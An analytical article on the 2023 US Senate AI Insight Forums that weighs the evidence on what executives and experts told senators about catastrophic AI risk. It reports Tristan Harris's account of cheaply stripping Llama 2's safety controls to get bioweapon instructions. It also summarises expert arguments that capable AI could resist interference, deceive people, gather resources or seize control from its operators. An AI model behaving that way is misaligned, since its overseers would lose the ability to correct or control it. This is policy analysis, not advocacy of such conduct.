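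The day before the forum, she had called for an investigation into Musk and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, after claims that he had limited the Ukrainian military's access to it. According to Michigan Public (2023), she said she was not able to confront him about the claims at the forum. Starlink was arguably off the subject, but the same rule also kept senators from asking Altman or Clark about their own models.

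Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to go in and talked to reporters outside. He called the forum "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech. Communications Daily (2023) confirmed that he did not attend and named him and Warren among the most vocal opponents of the closed session. Hawley also thought it wrong for senators to ask what he called "the biggest monopolists in the world" how to regulate their own industry, an objection that would apply equally to a televised meeting with the same guests.

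Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, incorrectly said that Congress had always conducted its business in the open. Committees can close meetings too, but they have to justify it publicly, and the forums' hosts did not.

In June 2023, before the forums began, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote to Schumer that the work of Congress "should be conducted in the open" and that he should hold public hearings. The passages that VentureBeat quoted objected to closed briefings senators had already received, though the letter is sometimes counted among the objections to the forums. The briefings were part of a separate series of three that summer, one of them classified, which the four senators had announced in a letter covered by Axios' *Senators to hold AI briefings* (2023). The group argued that if senators had learned of risks from AI systems, they should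 record them and make them public. That argument also applies to the forums, where several company leaders described such risks to senators.

### The hosts' defence

The hosts closed the forums mainly so that people would speak more freely. Schumer said he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation. Rounds said that keeping the public out would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and make senators comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Rounds's second reason hardly applied to the first forum, where most senators could not ask questions.

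Some evidence supports the first half. Capps thought the closed doors kept the discussion focused and that nobody was looking for a partisan moment on television. A prominent AI researcher quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* said it was hard to have a serious debate in a closed room tilted towards corporations. The researcher would say so only anonymously, in order to speak candidly, which unintentionally illustrated the hosts' point.

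The forums were much less private than that, however. More than 60 senators and the speakers' competitors heard the first one, and many of those present described it to reporters the same day. An executive would have been unwise to admit anything truly damaging there. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who took part in the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said". The hosts of the first forum gave up most of the accountability and probably gained only a little candour.

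They also said the forums would help senators of both parties learn together. Schumer claimed the vast majority of the Senate left the first one knowing a lot more about AI. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected "a nothingburger", said she had learned a lot. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, called the meeting helpful, though she did not understand why it was closed. Young said in November that he was "a little surprised" by how little disagreement there had been over the role of government, but few other Republicans were still coming by then. Apart from the two Republican hosts, the only Republican senator on Miller's lists for the last five forums is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana.

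The third argument was speed. In a letter to colleagues quoted by Fortune (2023), Schumer said the forums would work by "supercharging the Senate's typical process" so it could keep up with AI. Young added that they would let senators explore many topics in depth while leaving committees in charge of legislation. These reasons for bringing many experts together would apply equally to public forums. Schumer told reporters in September that future forums could be open to the public, but the hosts kept all nine closed.

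## The first Senate forum, 13 September 2023

The best-known speakers at the first forum were Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Eric Schmidt, Sundar Pichai of Google, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. There is no transcript, so only four kinds of evidence show what they told senators about severe risks.

- **Prepared text.** It gives the speaker's planned words exactly, but he may have changed or skipped some of them.
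- **The speaker's own words to reporters outside.** These are good evidence of what he thinks, but they don't show what he told the senators.
- **A named attendee's account.** It concerns the meeting itself, and the attendee has a reputation to lose if it is wrong.
- **An unnamed source.** This may also concern the meeting, but readers cannot tell who the person is or what they wanted from the story.

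The exact quotations mostly come from the first two kinds, which cannot prove what anyone said in the room.

### Musk's "civilizational risk"

Musk waved at reporters on his way in but did not answer their questions (Elkind, 2023, *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*, Fox News). Inside, he apparently spoke without a script, so there is probably no prepared text.

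Senator Cynthia Lummis, who attended the forum, told NBC News that Musk had used the phrase "civilizational risk". According to the website Teslarati's summary of NBC's report, the phrase struck her, and she wrote it in her notebook and later showed the page to two reporters. A written note is better evidence than memory alone, but hers, as reported, contains only the phrase, and nobody has published the sentence in which Musk used it.

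A second account came from an unnamed "person in the closed-door session", cited in Edgerton's (2023) Bloomberg article, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*. According to this person, Musk said AI could do a great deal of good but warned of risks to civilization. He told senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to focus on what he called deeper AI. He was particularly concerned about data centres so large that they could be seen from space, with intelligence that is hard to comprehend today. He also said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials on a trip to China.

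All of this extra detail comes from one unnamed person. Some of it also suited Musk's business interests, since Tesla sells driver-assistance software and would benefit if senators worried less about self-driving cars. His warning may still have been sincere, but a senator might have wanted to question it.

Bloomberg's source could have been Lummis herself, in which case the two reports would rest on a single witness. But the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites several attendees, also unnamed, who said that Musk had raised existential risks during the discussion. It is therefore very likely that Musk warned the senators about a danger to civilization as a whole, and fairly likely that he used Lummis's exact phrase.

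Later reports changed the wording and often dropped the source:

| Outlet | How it described the warning | Source it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Teslarati | AI "could pose" a civilizational risk if not regulated | Lummis, through NBC News |
| The Post Millennial | AI poses such a risk "to society and governments" | Lummis, through NBC News |
| Bloomberg's first report | "risks to civilization" | One unnamed person in the room |
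| Bloomberg's later report | The same words | None in the opening sentence |
| The New York Times | "civilizational risks", in the plural | None in the opening sentence |

The second row is from The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk warns senators AI poses civilizational risk to society*. The third and fourth rows refer to Edgerton's article and to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk* (2023). *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge ‘Getting This Right’ With A.I.*, an extract posted by Currier (2023), contains the New York Times wording.

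Teslarati's "could" and "if not regulated" make the warning conditional, while The Post Millennial's version is an unconditional claim about AI itself. The headline on Edgerton's article was stronger than either, with Musk telling senators that AI can "destroy civilization", though the unnamed person had described only a warning about risks. Any quotation of Musk that goes beyond Lummis's two words is therefore a reporter's paraphrase.

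### What Musk said outside

Musk was much more talkative outside the forum. The Dallas Express, citing NBC News, quotes him telling reporters after the meeting that "the question is really one of civilizational risk." This makes Lummis's account more believable, since it shows that he was using the phrase that day, but it doesn't prove that he said the same thing in the forum.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’ as tech luminaries attend closed-door session* (2023), he also told reporters that the chance that AI will "kill us all" is "above zero". He thought the chance was low, but said people should also consider how fragile human civilization is. He gave no figure. "Above zero" could mean one in a million or one in ten, and those probabilities might justify very different policies.

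He argued that even a small chance deserves action if the harm would be enormous. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much action to take and what to give up for it. It is also unclear whether he gave the senators the same qualification. No account of the meeting includes it, so the warning as reported sounds more alarming than the view he gave on the pavement.

Musk wanted an outside "referee" for the industry, like those in sport, Communications Daily reported. After the forum he met House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, then said there should be "some regulatory structure", according to The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023). But when reporters asked whether Congress was ready to take on the role, he answered "not yet", as Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee,’ but Congress is ‘not yet’ ready* recounts. SiliconANGLE adds that Musk,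 whose reported warning was the gravest of the executives', thought Congress should study AI before passing laws.

### Schmidt and Zuckerberg

Schmidt is the only other one of the eight whom attendees described as raising existential risks. The Associated Press attributed this to unnamed attendees and did not quote him. "Existential" may have been the reporters' summary, and he might have meant human extinction, a war fought with AI, or something else. Schmidt submitted a written statement for the ninth forum in December, but it is not evidence of what he said in September.

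Meta published Zuckerberg's opening remarks in full, so there is better evidence of what he planned to say. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), he named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI but did not name any catastrophe. His section on safety dealt with ordinary company practice, such as testing models, publishing guides for developers, banning certain uses and finding ways to label AI-generated content.

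He came closest to one near the end, where he discussed Meta's policy of releasing some models for anyone to download and modify. If AI systems ever got close to superintelligence, he wrote, the balance of considerations would shift and "we'll reconsider this approach." This concession implies that some systems could be too powerful to release openly. But he did not say how Meta would recognise that it was getting close, whether anyone outside Meta would have a say, or what would follow from reconsidering. Reconsidering would also come too late for any model people had already downloaded.

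He may not have read the sentence on superintelligence aloud. The text is marked "as prepared for delivery" and runs to a little over 700 words. Each participant had three minutes, so he would have had to speak at about 240 words a minute, far faster than most people talk. He must have overrun, rushed or cut something, and the sentence is in the last paragraph, where it would have been easiest to drop.

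### The executives who apparently said little about severe risk

The main reports of the forum attribute no remark about severe risk to Altman inside the room. This is the most surprising gap in the reports, because he had signed the statement on extinction risk in May and had testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, 2023). According to Elkind, Altman told reporters before he went in that he expected AI to create far more great new jobs than before, and he praised the lawmakers he had dealt with.

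Altman also told reporters that he thought some openly released models were fine, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Press Herald. But he said that "some things in the future" might not be suitable for open release, and that developers would have to evaluate models as they went. He named no specific dangers. According to the same article, attendees described some consensus on an international agency for AI, similar to nuclear regulators. Altman had already called for such an agency, but the article does not say whether he did so again at the forum.

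Pichai apparently talked mainly about benefits. According to the New York Times extract in Currier, he highlighted AI's potential to solve problems in health and energy. A Google spokesperson gave reporters a copy of his comments, from which The Hill reported only that he saw an important role for Congress. Outside the forum, he declined to discuss specifics but told the Associated Press that government should help with innovation and "building the right safeguards".

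Gates talked about using AI to feed the hungry, according to Schumer and attendees who talked to the Associated Press. The reports by the Associated Press, the Washington Post and The Hill do not attribute any remark about severe risk to Gates, Nadella or Huang. The three men may have raised the subject without anyone telling reporters, since reporters were more likely to hear about Musk.

| Speaker | On severe risk, planned or said in the room | Evidence for it | On severe risk, to reporters outside |
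|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI is a "civilizational risk" | Named attendee (Lummis); unnamed sources for the rest | A low but "above zero" chance that AI kills everyone |
| Schmidt | Raised existential risks | Unnamed attendees | Nothing reported |
| Zuckerberg | Would reconsider open release near superintelligence | Prepared text | Nothing reported |
| Altman | Nothing reported | None | Some future models may not be suitable for open release |
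| Pichai | Nothing reported | None | Only general support for safeguards |
| Gates | Nothing reported | None | Nothing reported |
| Nadella | Nothing reported | None | Nothing reported |
| Huang | Nothing reported | None | Nothing reported |

Two on-the-record accounts show that severe risks were nevertheless part of the discussion. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, Schumer referred twice to "doomsday scenarios" that people had raised in the room, without saying who. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told the Washington Post she had tried to counterbalance the idea that AI would be dangerous because it worked too well for its makers to control, which suggests that loss of control came up in some form. She wanted senators to look at systems that fail in ordinary use, often harming people who are poorly represented in the data. For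 example, GPT-4's good results on a medical school entrance exam did not make it fit for medical use.

### The show of hands

When Schumer came out, he told reporters that he had asked the room "is government needed to play a role in regulating AI" and that "every single person raised their hands". This wording comes from his office's transcript, and Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) quotes the question in the same form. He was recalling it afterwards, so he may have worded it a little differently in the room. At the second forum, according to Miller, he reminded the participants of a slightly different question, whether the government needs to play a role.

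Schumer is a named attendee but not a neutral one, since he had organised the meeting to build support for legislation. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the hands went up, because The Washington Post reported it as fact and no participant seems to have denied it. The Post also makes clear that it was the executives and advocates who raised their hands. Without that detail, Schumer's statement that he had asked "everyone in the room" could suggest that more than 60 senators had also raised their hands for regulation.

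The roadmap describes a broader agreement than the one Schumer reported in September. Schumer had asked only about regulation, but the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in the roadmap that all attendees agreed on an important role for government in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". Fostering innovation can simply mean spending public money on it, which AI companies had good reason to support.

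Even his narrower question left almost everything open, because it asked only whether government should have "a role" in regulating AI. An executive who answered no would have been telling competitors and most of the Senate that government should have no part in it. Few people hold that view, and even fewer would announce it there, so a yes reveals very little about what an executive wanted.

The main policy choices were much more specific:

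- **Licensing** would require a company to get permission before it builds or sells certain systems. The chief executive of IBM, Arvind Krishna, opposed licences at the forum, according to the attendees who talked to the Associated Press, while other companies favoured them. If Schumer's account is right, Krishna and the supporters of licences all raised their hands.
- **Liability** determines who pays after a system has caused harm. Courts could handle this without any licence or new regulator. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had just proposed to make clear that an existing legal shield for technology companies would not protect AI companies from lawsuits, The Hill reported. An executive could support regulation in general and still fight this.
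- **A new agency** would decide who enforces the rules. Schumer told reporters that some attendees wanted one, while others preferred to give the leading role to existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's standards are mostly voluntary, so someone who wanted nothing stricter could also have raised a hand honestly.

Hawley, who had stayed away from the forum, told reporters that executives support regulation in concept but balk at specific proposals. He had an interest in saying so because he was promoting one, but Krishna's position fits his complaint. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, was much more hopeful about the meeting, but according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy' if Washington doesn't act*, he also said the participants had not discussed in detail how to regulate.

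The vote was still somewhat useful to Schumer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who took part in the second forum, told Miller that it had set a baseline, so people could move on to what the rules should be and how they should work. But the unanimity also depended on who was invited. The investor Marc Andreessen was not at the first forum. He came to the second, a week after publishing a manifesto that attacked AI regulation.

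### The dispute over Meta's open model

The sharpest exchange reported from the forum was between Harris and Zuckerberg. Harris said his team had spent little money and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. He said the model had then produced instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

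The evidence is stronger for Harris's side than for Zuckerberg's, because Harris has spoken publicly about what he did. He and his co-founder Aza Raskin, who also attended, discussed their statements and their criticism of Meta's model on the podcast that accompanies the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*. Harris also said in a statement to the Washington Post that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". The account of Zuckerberg's reply comes from two unnamed people whom the Press Herald article describes as familiar with the meeting, but who may not have attended it. Meta declined to comment.

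SiliconANGLE reported a fuller answer from Zuckerberg, in which he admitted that open models carry risks but insisted that Meta was working hard to make them safe. Some of what it attributes to him, such as the argument that openness "democratizes access", is close to his prepared text, so the report may not be independent evidence of the exchange.

Accounts also differ on who came out better. Benzinga's much later article, *Zuckerberg's Takedown of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees Bursting Into Laughter*, quotes an unnamed official as saying it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be" and reports that the audience laughed at Zuckerberg's answer. The Washington Post's earlier report described a generally cordial atmosphere with some disagreement over open models, and did not mention laughter.

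Harris and Zuckerberg were partly arguing about different things. Harris's demonstration, if he described it correctly, showed that users could remove Meta's controls, but not that the instructions were accurate or that anyone could have followed them. Zuckerberg was addressing whether the model added to the danger. If the same information was already easy to find, the extra risk might be small. But a model can also gather scattered information, explain it and answer questions about it, which a search engine in 2023 did much less well. None of the reports mentions a test of whether people with the model got further than people with only the internet, which would have been needed to settle the question.

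Harris's point about the controls was harder to answer. In his prepared text, Zuckerberg listed Meta's safeguards, including filters that cloud companies would add to the versions "most people will actually use". Someone who wants to build a weapon is unlikely to use those versions, and can run a downloaded copy without the filters. Zuckerberg also argued that open software is safer because many people can find its faults and share repairs. That works for users who want the repairs, but someone who has deliberately removed a safety control doesn't want them, and Meta cannot take back the copy.

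Zuckerberg also argued that American companies should set the world's technical standard, and pointed out that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. If other countries were going to release similar models anyway, Meta would have prevented less harm by holding back its own. This was probably a better reply to Harris than the one about the internet, although nobody reported that he used it in the exchange.

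### Length, attendance and written statements

The accounts disagree even on how long the forum lasted. The New York Times called it a three-hour meeting, while the Washington Post reported a six-hour session. The Times may have counted only the morning, since the Post said that Schumer moderated for three hours in the morning and Rounds took over after an hour's break. The Post Millennial gave the scheduled hours as 10 a.m. to 5 p.m.

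Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) cites Schumer's figure of more than 60 senators as attendance at the morning session. The Post reported that he claimed more than two-thirds of the Senate, or at least 67. Senators came and went, and the roadmap's appendix does not list them, so it is impossible to say which were there when Musk spoke. SiliconANGLE's claim that "dozens" of union leaders, advocates and researchers attended alongside the executives must be wrong, because the appendix lists only 31 participants in all.

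The appendix confirms that Jack Clark took part for Anthropic, but the main press reports do not mention anything he said. The UN, by contrast, had recorded his speech to the Security Council word for word two months earlier.

The appendix has no written statements for this forum, so the hosts probably did not collect any, though some participants may have given texts to senators privately. Besides Zuckerberg's remarks and the copy of Pichai's, reporters obtained an excerpt from union leader Liz Shuler's speech and Senator Rounds's prepared comments. Neither shows what an AI company told the Senate.

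### What cannot be established

- The sentence in which Musk used the phrase "civilizational risk", and whether he told senators that he thought the chance of disaster was low.
- Which existential risks Schmidt raised, and whether he proposed any response.
- Whether Altman, Pichai, Gates, Nadella, Huang or Clark said anything about severe risk in the room.
- Whether Zuckerberg read out his sentence on superintelligence.
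- The exact wording of Schumer's question as he asked it, and whether anyone qualified their answer.
- What Llama 2 told Harris's team, and whether it would have helped anyone make a weapon.

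## The Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", 6 December 2023

The eighth forum covered long-term and catastrophic risks. It is better documented than the September meeting because nearly every participant submitted a written statement and several described the discussion to reporters under their own names. Senator Schumer's office published statements from 15 of the 17 participants in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and the roadmap adds one from Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University. Participants wrote these statements, which run up to five pages, before the meeting.

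Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, the head of its new Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks. Neither company's chief executive took part.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI put in writing

Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, and Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, both treated catastrophe as a real possibility. Kaplan discussed it in more detail.

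| Subject | Kaplan, Anthropic | Mądry, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Misuse, such as terrorists or states making biological weapons; models that cause destruction by acting against their designers' intent | Persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; risks nobody has recognised yet |
| Loss of control | Systems may be hard to steer once they are nearly as intelligent and aware of their surroundings as their designers | Only the words "model autonomy" |
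| Timing | Effects like those of the industrial revolution could start "perhaps in the coming decade" | None |
| The company's promise | Stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and a pause in training if the safeguards fall behind | Tests, forecasts, and thresholds that trigger changes in how OpenAI secures, develops and releases models |
| Request to Congress | None | None |

Kaplan based his timing on the growth of the largest models. He wrote that the computation used for them had been increasing tenfold each year, and that larger models had become predictably more capable. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so he saw plenty of room for growth. This is a good reason to expect more capable systems, but it doesn't show that they would be dangerous. He gave two "commonsense" reasons to think they could be: they might be hard to control, and rapid progress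 would disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between nations.

He also wrote twice that the systems of 2023 posed no imminent concern, and he admitted that almost everyone who had thought their own work might be among the biggest developments in history had been wrong. He thought that making AI safe might even turn out to be easy, but that it was prudent to prepare for worse.

Kaplan explained why a company worried about powerful AI builds it. He argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need such systems to study. He acknowledged that this work could speed up the release of dangerous technology and called the choice a balancing act. His argument shows that someone concerned with safety should have access to the most capable models, but not that it has to be a company selling them. He also gave senators no way to tell whether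 Anthropic was striking the balance well.

Mądry's text was much less informative. He did not explain "autonomy", which in AI safety usually refers to a model's ability to act, copy itself or gain resources without human help. A senator new to the subject could not have learned from him why autonomy was listed with nuclear weapons. He wanted to move the debate from hypothetical scenarios to measurements, much as Jack Clark had at the UN, but he reported no measurements of any OpenAI model.

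Neither Mądry nor Kaplan asked Congress for a law, an agency or money. Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May, but Mądry did not repeat the idea. Kaplan came closest to proposing a policy when he suggested that company policies like Anthropic's could serve as a prototype for later regulation.

Two of the academics asked for far more. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on the methods behind modern AI. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wanted developers to show that potentially catastrophic systems were safe before fully training or releasing them, and regulators to hold an off-switch. He also proposed several government-funded non-profit laboratories in different democracies, which would be one answer to Kaplan's argument that safety research needs frontier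 models.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also put the burden of proof on developers. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) said they should have to show, at a minimum, that their systems would not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Developers in 2023 could not prove that a chatbot would never defame anyone, so a regulator applying this rule strictly would have had to keep every major chatbot off the market. Russell might have accepted that, since he wanted the rule to push companies into research on making AI predictable.

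### Bourgon's argument for expecting a loss of control

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley founded in 2000. Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, made a stronger claim than either company. If developers built smarter-than-human AI with anything like the understanding they had in 2023, he wrote, people would lose control of it, and the most likely outcome was human extinction. He got there in four steps:

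1. Developers will probably soon build systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. A growing number of researchers thought this likely within ten years and possible within a few.
2. Progress won't stop at the human level. When researchers automated chess, machines soon overtook people for good, and Bourgon expected the same with science, persuasion and planning how to gain power.
3. Developers grow these systems through training and do not design them piece by piece. They can see the trillions of numbers inside but cannot read from them what the system is trying to do.
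4. When a more intelligent party has different goals from a less intelligent one, the latter tends to lose. Humans have driven many species extinct without hating them.

The third step was the best supported. Kaplan, whose company was trying to work out what happens inside these models, also called it a very difficult problem. The second step was weaker, because a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won, while a scientist often has to wait for an experiment.

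The biggest gap is between the third and fourth steps. If nobody knows a system's goals, those goals might be harmful, but not knowing them does not by itself make harm the most likely result. Bourgon does not explain in the statement why harmless goals would be rare.

Russell and Bengio gave part of the missing explanation. Russell wrote that a capable system may resist interference, gather resources and deceive people in pursuit of almost any fixed objective, because each of these helps it succeed. He thought social media algorithms had already shown a mild version of the problem by manipulating people to get more clicks. Bengio described how a system that developers train by rewarding good behaviour might start to pursue the reward itself, and take control from its operators to keep receiving it. He thought people could also give up control gradually, as organisations handed decisions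 to faster and cheaper machines to keep up with their competitors.

Bengio was more careful. He called catastrophe a distinct possibility and admitted there was a limit to anyone's confidence about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory. The arguments support Bengio's claim better than Bourgon's prediction. A distinct possibility of extinction would still justify expensive precautions, so Bourgon may have claimed more than he needed to.

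His requests were also the most far-reaching. He wanted countries to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe, and to enforce this by controlling advanced chips. For the United States, he proposed a licensing office, a register of chips, and mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities. He also noted that President Biden's recent executive order on AI required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run tests, so a company could avoid an awkward report by not testing.

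### The opposing cases

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Casado (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that the real threat was "AI doomerism". He wrote that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and that their alarm could lead to rules that big companies would use to shut out start-ups. He particularly wanted to protect open-source models like Meta's, and he warned that heavy regulation would let China catch up.

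Casado's point about start-ups, which sceptics of AI regulation had also made in July, has some merit whatever the size of the risk. It is a reason to design rules carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether advanced AI could escape control, and he offered no data of his own to show that it couldn't.

Casado wrote, incorrectly, that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, meaning that people could now explain how AI models reach their conclusions. Kaplan, Russell and Bengio all told the same forum that people could not do this. The error matters because Casado's case for the safety of open-source AI relied, like Zuckerberg's in September, on many people checking the software for flaws. They can check ordinary code line by line, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Outsiders do learn a lot by experimenting on open models, which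 would have been a better argument.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who heads the investment firm AI Fund, did try to put a number on the danger. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, recommended listing the steps needed for a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. For AI wiping out humanity within 100 years, he used three steps:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 1 in 1,000).
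- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100).
- The rogue system gains the means to do it, for instance through nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100).

These multiply to 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

The method shows a critic exactly where to disagree, but the steps depend on each other. An AI system clever enough to hide a murderous goal from its developers would also be better than most at fooling other systems and getting weapons. If the second and third steps each had an even chance once the first had happened, the result would rise 2,500-fold, to 1 in 4,000. The other leading systems might also share the fault, since companies train them in similar ways. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction and leaves out outcomes in which people survive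 but permanently lose control.

Ng supported his low figure for the first step with the good behaviour of existing models. In a letter to readers the following week, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023), he described giving GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans were their biggest cause. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. This was a sensible check on a crude version of the fear, but it tested a claim that Bourgon, his main opponent, did not make. Bourgon had written that present-day AI was not an existential threat.

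Ng also argued that government should regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying models. He compared models to electric motors, which can power a blender or a machine in a weapons laboratory, and which nobody regulates by horsepower. But a general model, unlike a motor, might give its owner advice on building the weapon. If so, the danger exists before anyone has turned the model into a product.

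Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, took a middle position. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, accepted that advanced AI could in theory cause an existential disaster by accident, through misuse or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. But she objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which she thought made scientists look arrogant and apocalypse look inevitable. She compared the fear with earlier worries that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

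The collider is a good example of a frightening story that did not come true, but the AI case differs in two important ways. Physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years without doing harm. There is no comparable evidence for machines more intelligent than people. Also, no one was trying to make a dangerous black hole, whereas several companies were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

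Omaar still proposed preparing for the risk, through an institute that would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to alert if it appeared. She modelled the idea on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. An agreed definition would have helped the forum too. The plan's main weakness is that AI companies would take part voluntarily, and a company close to AGI would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An alert sent once AGI exists would also come too late for Bourgon, who wanted proof of safety first.

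### The evidence on biological weapons

Most of the statements dealt with future systems that nobody could examine, but biological weapons were an exception. Rocco Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing existing models for Anthropic and other developers since February. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), he gave senators more experimental detail than Kaplan or Mądry did.

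His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked the models each one at least ten times because their answers vary. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly every time. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus that could cause a pandemic, judged that the models could help with common laboratory problems as well as a trained researcher could.

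Casagrande's team also tested versions that simulated the models of several months to a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These did significantly worse. He concluded that models able to give real help with misuse might be available as soon as the following year. Kaplan had named the same danger but wrote that current systems were no imminent concern. Both could have been right, but a senator who read only Kaplan would have thought the danger much less urgent.

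Alexander J. Titus, a life sciences researcher at the University of Southern California, raised the same objection that Mark Zuckerberg had made to Tristan Harris in September, that an attacker might find the same information online (*Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, 2023). Titus had asked several teams how much their models added to what was already on the internet, and wrote that to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison.

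Casagrande described a first attempt, a study that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran with Gryphon's help. Teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better at operational planning, but not at the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were few teams, and no large comparison existed yet. The study also could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory.

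Ng doubted that AI would make much difference. He wrote in his letter that if a tool speeds up a step that takes 10 per cent of the work, at least 90 per cent remains. This is true of total effort, but a person who lacks one essential piece of knowledge can't finish at all, so supplying it might matter more than the hours it saves. Ng also expected an early warning, because drug companies would first use AI to create many cheap new medicines. That might work for newly invented organisms, but it would be less reliable for the help Casagrande had tested, which included obtaining and handling known pathogens.

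Titus also wrote that if fear led Congress to restrict AI in biology too tightly, people could die for lack of medicines that AI would have helped develop. He wanted regular measurements of what models add to existing dangers, so that lawmakers could avoid restricting AI too little or too much.

### Thirty seconds on doom and hope

In a public speech that day, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer said the forum would begin at 10:30 a.m. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) set out a plan for an hour on risks followed by an hour on solutions. He asked participants to avoid worn comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear weapons. He also referred to an AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god", the sort of language Omaar had criticised.

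His best-known question is not in that text. According to Miller, he began by giving the 17 participants thirty seconds each to state two probabilities for AGI, their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". No published account defines p(hope), which presumably meant the chance of a very good outcome. The accounts also don't specify what period he had in mind, or whether he meant the chance of disaster overall or the chance if someone builds AGI. A person who thinks AGI is very dangerous but unlikely to arrive this century could give a low overall probability of disaster this century, but a high one if someone builds AGI.

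Three answers are partly known, all from the participants' own later interviews:

- **Bourgon** gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered to him, because a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette are all unacceptably dangerous.
- **Omaar** gave a comparison. She put the chance in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven disasters, such as physicists creating a black hole.
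- **Russell** rejected the question. He said that doom is "a decision problem" and that people are not predicting the weather, because they are deciding what will happen.

Russell also said that a number of people had answered zero, but he did not name them. The answers of the other 14 participants are unknown.

Bourgon had a point about precision, because few people would accept any of the risks in his three examples (50, 25 and about 17 per cent) when humanity's survival is at stake. But the number matters when people disagree as widely as they did at this forum. Ng's written estimate was less than a millionth of the odds in Russian roulette, and a government that believed him would reasonably spend its money on something else.

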